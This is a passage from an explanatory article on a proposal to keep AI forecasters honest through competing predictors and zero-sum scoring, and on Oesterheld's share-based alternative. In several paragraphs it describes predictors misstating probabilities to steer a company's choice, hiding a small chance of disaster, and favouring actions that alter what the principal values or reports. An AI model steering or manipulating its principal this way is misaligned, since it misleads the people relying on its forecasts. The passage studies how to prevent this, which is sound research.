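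Slight differences between forecasts can help a model escape a mistake. Suppose solar's true chance is 0.5, but the two forecasts for it are 0.06 and 0.04, while both forecasts for wind are 0.05. Under the optimistic-max rule the company builds solar, and the more accurate forecast gains 2 × (0.46² − 0.44²) = 0.036. With a single model reporting 0.04, the company would have kept choosing wind, and no solar outcome would have corrected the forecast. Hudson gives a similar explanation for the faster improvement with dropout.

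The results changed little when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score, added predictors, trained the models on historical data first or chose only from the better half of the actions. The main experiments gave every action some chance of being chosen, so they didn't test the claim that a principal can always take the best action and still get honest forecasts. Under a strict max rule, training in small steps may leave the company stuck with the worse plant, as it can with a single predictor. The theorem describes the equilibria but doesn't show that training will reach one.

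It is also unclear how to build competition into the training of a large language model, because most of that training uses text that the model's predictions can't affect. Hudson suggests adding forecasts that influence the decisions of simple AI systems, since using human decision makers would cost too much. The model might then learn to avoid steering decisions in those exercises but not elsewhere, though Hudson thinks this would be a somewhat unnatural way for it to generalise.

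### Oesterheld's objection

Caspar Oesterheld, who developed the share-based rules with Conitzer, responded to the 2023 proposal with a simpler way to use two predictors. One recommends an action and receives a share of the resulting utility. The other forecasts the outcome of that action and receives an ordinary proper score. Because the second predictor can't change the choice, it has no reason to misstate the probabilities. The company gets the best action and a full forecast of its outcome, even if the two predictors know different things.

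Hudson replied that the company would have to specify its utility function to pay the recommender, and that anyone who could do this might as well train an AI system to maximise it. Oesterheld answered that the company only has to value the one outcome that occurs, after it occurs. Under Hudson's scheme, it must compare distributions of hypothetical outcomes before it acts, which may be harder. Hudson acknowledges that people struggle to compare distributions over ten or more outcomes, and sometimes fewer. One suggested remedy is to have two AI systems debate how to group the outcomes, so the principal can focus on the differences that matter.

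They also disagreed about whether a person should see the forecasts before choosing an action. Hudson considered this safer than letting a formula choose, because a formula may leave out something bad that a person would notice. Oesterheld pointed out that share-based payments also allow a person to see the forecasts first. A single predictor could forecast the results of every action, the company could choose one, and the payment could depend on the expected utility implied by the forecast and the utility obtained. Oesterheld also worried that judging forecasts instead of results would reward predictors for finding actions that merely look good.

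Both methods let the company read the forecasts, as Oesterheld says, but they don't make those forecasts equally trustworthy. By Oesterheld and Conitzer's theorem, a predictor paid in shares who knows the company's preferences has no strict incentive to be honest about anything beyond the expected utility. That includes a small chance of disaster, which a person reading the forecast might be looking for. The two-predictor version does give an incentive to report such details honestly, but only if the company follows the recommendation automatically. If the company might reject solar after reading the forecast, the second predictor can steer it towards wind by making solar look bad. Zero-sum scoring lets a person read the forecasts and then choose, provided that the predictors have the same knowledge.

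Oesterheld also conceded that zero-sum scoring works for any consistent ranking of distributions, though he considered this advantage minor. One such ranking is that of the broadcaster who wants the most evenly balanced football match, for whom no recommendation rule exists. For a principal who maximises expected utility, a difference that Hudson raises in the paper may matter more. Some actions change what the principal values or its ability to report those values, and an adviser paid according to that report would gain from any action that led the principal to give a higher figure.
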